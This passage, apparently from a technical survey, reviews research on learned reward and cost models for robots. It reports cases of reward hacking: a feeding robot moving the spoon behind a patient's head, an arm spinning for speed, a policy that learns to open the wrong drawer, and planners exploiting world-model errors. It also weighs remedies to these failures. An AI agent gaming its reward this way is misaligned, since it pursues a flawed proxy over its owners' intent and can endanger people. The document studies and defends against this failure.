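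| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-joint arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Under each learned reward, the policy trained on it also scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124 for feeding). The problem therefore came from the learned reward, not from the training algorithm.

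In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The model learned to prefer a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have learned to prefer a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are equal until the spoon passes the mouth. After that the signed distance becomes negative, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored even better than feeding the patient. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin because the model rewarded speed. Good recordings had contained slightly more fast movement, so the model gave speed a small positive weight, which dominated the score at extreme speeds.

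Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needed. Lacking a relevant input was even more harmful than having a misleading one. When the model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant inputs. Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour, since some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

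*CriticHack* reports a failure that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. Luo and colleagues asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it on the scores of Robometer, a general-purpose model that rates robot videos against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, the share of wrong-drawer failures was 8% before training, 24% after training on Robometer's scores and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

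Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved almost nothing. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Opening the wrong drawer scored no higher than opening the right one, but it scored well above achieving almost nothing, which was the result of most early runs. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces, so opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both became more common.

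This suggests a test that an owner can do before training starts. The owner runs the current policy, sorts its runs by outcome and checks which kinds of failure score above the average of the runs they could replace. The test's predictions held in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which one of three arrangements would cause trouble, and the share of wrong stacks in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%. An owner could adapt the test to a limit by listing the known kinds of violation and checking the score of each separately. The test would not reveal a violation that the current policy never commits.

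### A reward that fails on a new agent

The agents described so far were trained on a finished reward model. When an agent and its reward model learn together, new labels correct the model wherever the agent currently goes, so the agent can end up behaving well even if the final model is poor elsewhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch.

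On a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues fitted each reward to 2,000 simulated comparisons and varied how long the original agent trained, from one million to eight million steps. At each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. The longer the original agents trained, the better they ran and the worse the new agents did. With eight million steps, nearly all the labelled segments showed good running. The researchers suggest that this left the reward model with too little data on the progression from bad running to good, which is where a new agent starts.

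The mechanism was easier to see in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents seldom visited the other room, so the labels contained little information about it, and single networks scored some of its squares higher than anywhere the agent had been. Some new agents trained on a single network's scores did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the false high scores mostly averaged out. The effect of longer training did not appear in a smaller grid.

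When a learned reward describes a goal, one can discard it after training and keep the agent. But a main reason for keeping a limit separate from the goal is to reuse it when the task changes. Each new task then means training a new policy against a frozen limit, the same setup in which these rewards failed. Before reusing a limit, the owner should train at least one new agent under it, preferably in a simulator, and watch what the agent does.

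### Mistakes that a limit hides

When the model wrongly marks an area of floor as forbidden, a robot that obeys the limit collects no evidence to correct the mistake, as the tests of RLSF suggested. An area wrongly marked as allowed is easier to correct, because the robot eventually drives there, but it has at least one accident in the process.

Wrong "unsafe" labels therefore accumulate, whereas a wrong "safe" label lasts only until somebody judges the next visit. Suppose one wrong "unsafe" label permanently closes a patch of floor, and each open patch has a 2% chance of getting one in each round of labelling. After 50 rounds, only $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, of the safe floor would still be open. A real model needs more than one label to change its prediction, so safe floor would still be lost, but more slowly.

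The evidence for this problem is mostly indirect, because nobody seems to have measured how much safe behaviour a learned limit prevents over a long period.

How much of the evidence the robot can still collect depends on how strict the limit is. A veto before execution cuts it off completely, a limit on average cost allows a few visits, and CDP's threshold blocks no movement at all. A limit that applies only in the real room would let the robot collect bad examples in a simulator, provided the simulator is realistic enough for the labels to carry over.

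The owner can also judge forbidden behaviour without having the robot perform it. ReQueST uses invented trajectories for this, and DROPJ has a person drive in a world model. Either method could concentrate on segments just beyond the current limit. In the real room, the owner could occasionally send the robot slowly into a forbidden patch that looks harmless, keeping a hand on the stop switch.

### Labelling what the agent does now

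Fresh labels from the agent's own behaviour helped most in Bakshi and Bose's tests. They kept the total for the drawer task at 500 simulated labels but used half of them on runs by a planner whose model was fitted to the other half. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. With a penalty for disagreement between models as well, it scored 975, about the same as with 2,000 labels from the original recordings. PbCRL's second stage of labelling applies the same remedy to a learned cost.

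The remedy did not work for Tien and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and trained the reward model and the policy further. The reward models still predicted the labels almost perfectly, but the policies still performed badly. The two experiments used different tasks, algorithms and numbers of labels, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

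Better-chosen comparisons may help. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a reward that a person wrote. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, then has a labeller compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy known to be safe. Suppose the written reward scores a short cut through the puddle at 5 and the detour at 3, but the labeller prefers the detour. The correction could raise the detour's score or lower the short cut's, and the method favours the latter. It also leaves the written reward unchanged where the labeller already agrees with it.

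On a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards, the method needed substantially fewer simulated comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But its bias towards lowering scores is suited to correcting behaviour that was wrongly allowed. The bias initially works against raising the score of wrongly forbidden behaviour, although the method relaxes it over time.

Fresh labels cost the owner's time throughout training, and they arrive only after the agent has done something worth correcting.

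### Trusting the score less where models disagree

Another remedy is to fit several models and subtract a measure of their disagreement from the average score, so that behaviour has to score well on all of them. Bakshi and Bose subtracted one standard deviation across five models. On the drawer task with simulated labels, the agent using hard search opened the drawer in all ten runs and earned 801, compared with 504 with a single model. With the researcher's labels it opened the drawer once in ten runs, and on the plate task it earned 406, slightly less than the 436 it earned with a single model.

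Disagreement between the models can reveal only the mistakes they do not share. All five learned from the same labels, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. If every good crossing in the labels was slow, all five models might learn to reward slowness and give similarly acceptable scores to crawling through the puddle.

This kind of caution needs no extra labels and little extra computing, but it also keeps the robot off floor that is merely unfamiliar. Under a limit, wrongly forbidden regions then become more common and harder to correct. The owner could use the disagreement both to keep the robot out of those regions for now and to decide which regions to label first.

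### Keeping close to known behaviour

An agent that stays near recorded behaviour also stays where the model has been tested. Bakshi and Bose prove how much this can guarantee. Suppose the planner has $N$ candidate plans and shares its choice equally among the $k$ with the highest scores. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the model's errors over the candidates. Compared with picking a candidate at random, the true gain is at least

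$$\text{predicted gain}-\sigma\sqrt{\frac Nk-1}.$$

For 256 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best one scores about 2.8 above average. If $\sigma=0.5$, the guarantee for picking it is $2.8-0.5\times16=-5.2$, so the choice could be much worse than picking at random from all 256. Picking at random from the top half has a lower predicted gain, 0.8, but a positive guarantee of $0.8-0.5=0.3$. When the errors vary as much as the scores, no way of choosing has a positive guarantee, and the best policy is not to search.

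The spread of the model's errors is unknown in practice. Bakshi and Bose estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and counting how often the model agreed with their ranking, then used the estimate to set the strength of the search. With this rule, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs on both the drawer and the plate, earning 840 and 959. The rule was the safest method they tried, but the cloned policy earned more, 898 and 1,111, without a learned score. On these two tasks, the rule protected the robot mainly by making it search less. On hopping, the robot earned 539 with the rule, slightly more than the cloned policy's 502.

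In those tests, a program ranked the 100 pairs by their true reward. When the researcher who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the rule relied too heavily on the model, and the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened the drawer in all 10 when the other researcher ranked the pairs. An owner should probably have somebody else check the model, since the person who labelled the training data can repeat the same mistake.

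Tien and colleagues trained a second network to tell recorded behaviour from the agent's, and lowered the agent's reward during training when its behaviour looked unfamiliar. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the results got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the second network as well. Distance from the starting policy isn't a reliable warning sign either. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, policies trained on Robometer's scores had moved about as far as policies whose rewards caused no such trouble.

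A robot that stays close to the behaviour it copies can hardly improve on it. If the recorded drivers always skimmed the edge of the puddle, the robot will too.

### Repairing an exploited world model

A planner can also exploit errors in its world model, for example by sending the robot through a dry gap that appears in the simulated puddle but not in the real one. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues that caution and staying near the data both give up the generalisation that makes a world model useful, so it corrects the world model with comparisons instead.

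The labeller has to judge which trajectory is more realistic, rather than which is better. Suppose an agent in a maze reaches its goal in three simulated steps by passing through a wall, and in seven by going round. A person asked which run is better may pick the faster one and reinforce the error, but will probably reject it if asked which is more realistic. Recognising that the faster run is unrealistic takes no expertise.

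In the Bradley–Terry formula, RENEW replaces a segment's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to it:

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\log\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\hat T$ is the world model's probability for the next state. If it gives the realistic step a probability of 0.2 and the step through the wall 0.3, the formula predicts that people choose the realistic one with a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.3)=0.4$. When the labeller does choose it, training makes that step more likely relative to the other. RENEW takes most of its questions from places where several copies of the world model disagree.

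With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted steps in a ten-by-ten maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the program chose the questions uniformly. In a 20-by-20 maze, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW's questions improved an already trained model, while uniformly chosen questions made it worse. Learning a world model from comparisons alone is far less practical, because it took about a million labels to match or beat 1,000 observed steps.

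A program that knew the true next state gave all the labels, so the study did not test the claim that people can easily do this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but not whether an agent stopped exploiting the model. The remaining errors could still matter. If 94.9% of steps are correct and errors are independent, a 20-step plan has only a 35% chance of containing no errors, and a planner will favour plans that score higher because of an error.

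Repairing the world model does not correct errors in the preference model. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the exact simulator with a learned one, hard search with the true reward still earned 1,013 on the drawer task, more than the cloned policy, but hard search with the learned reward earned 650.
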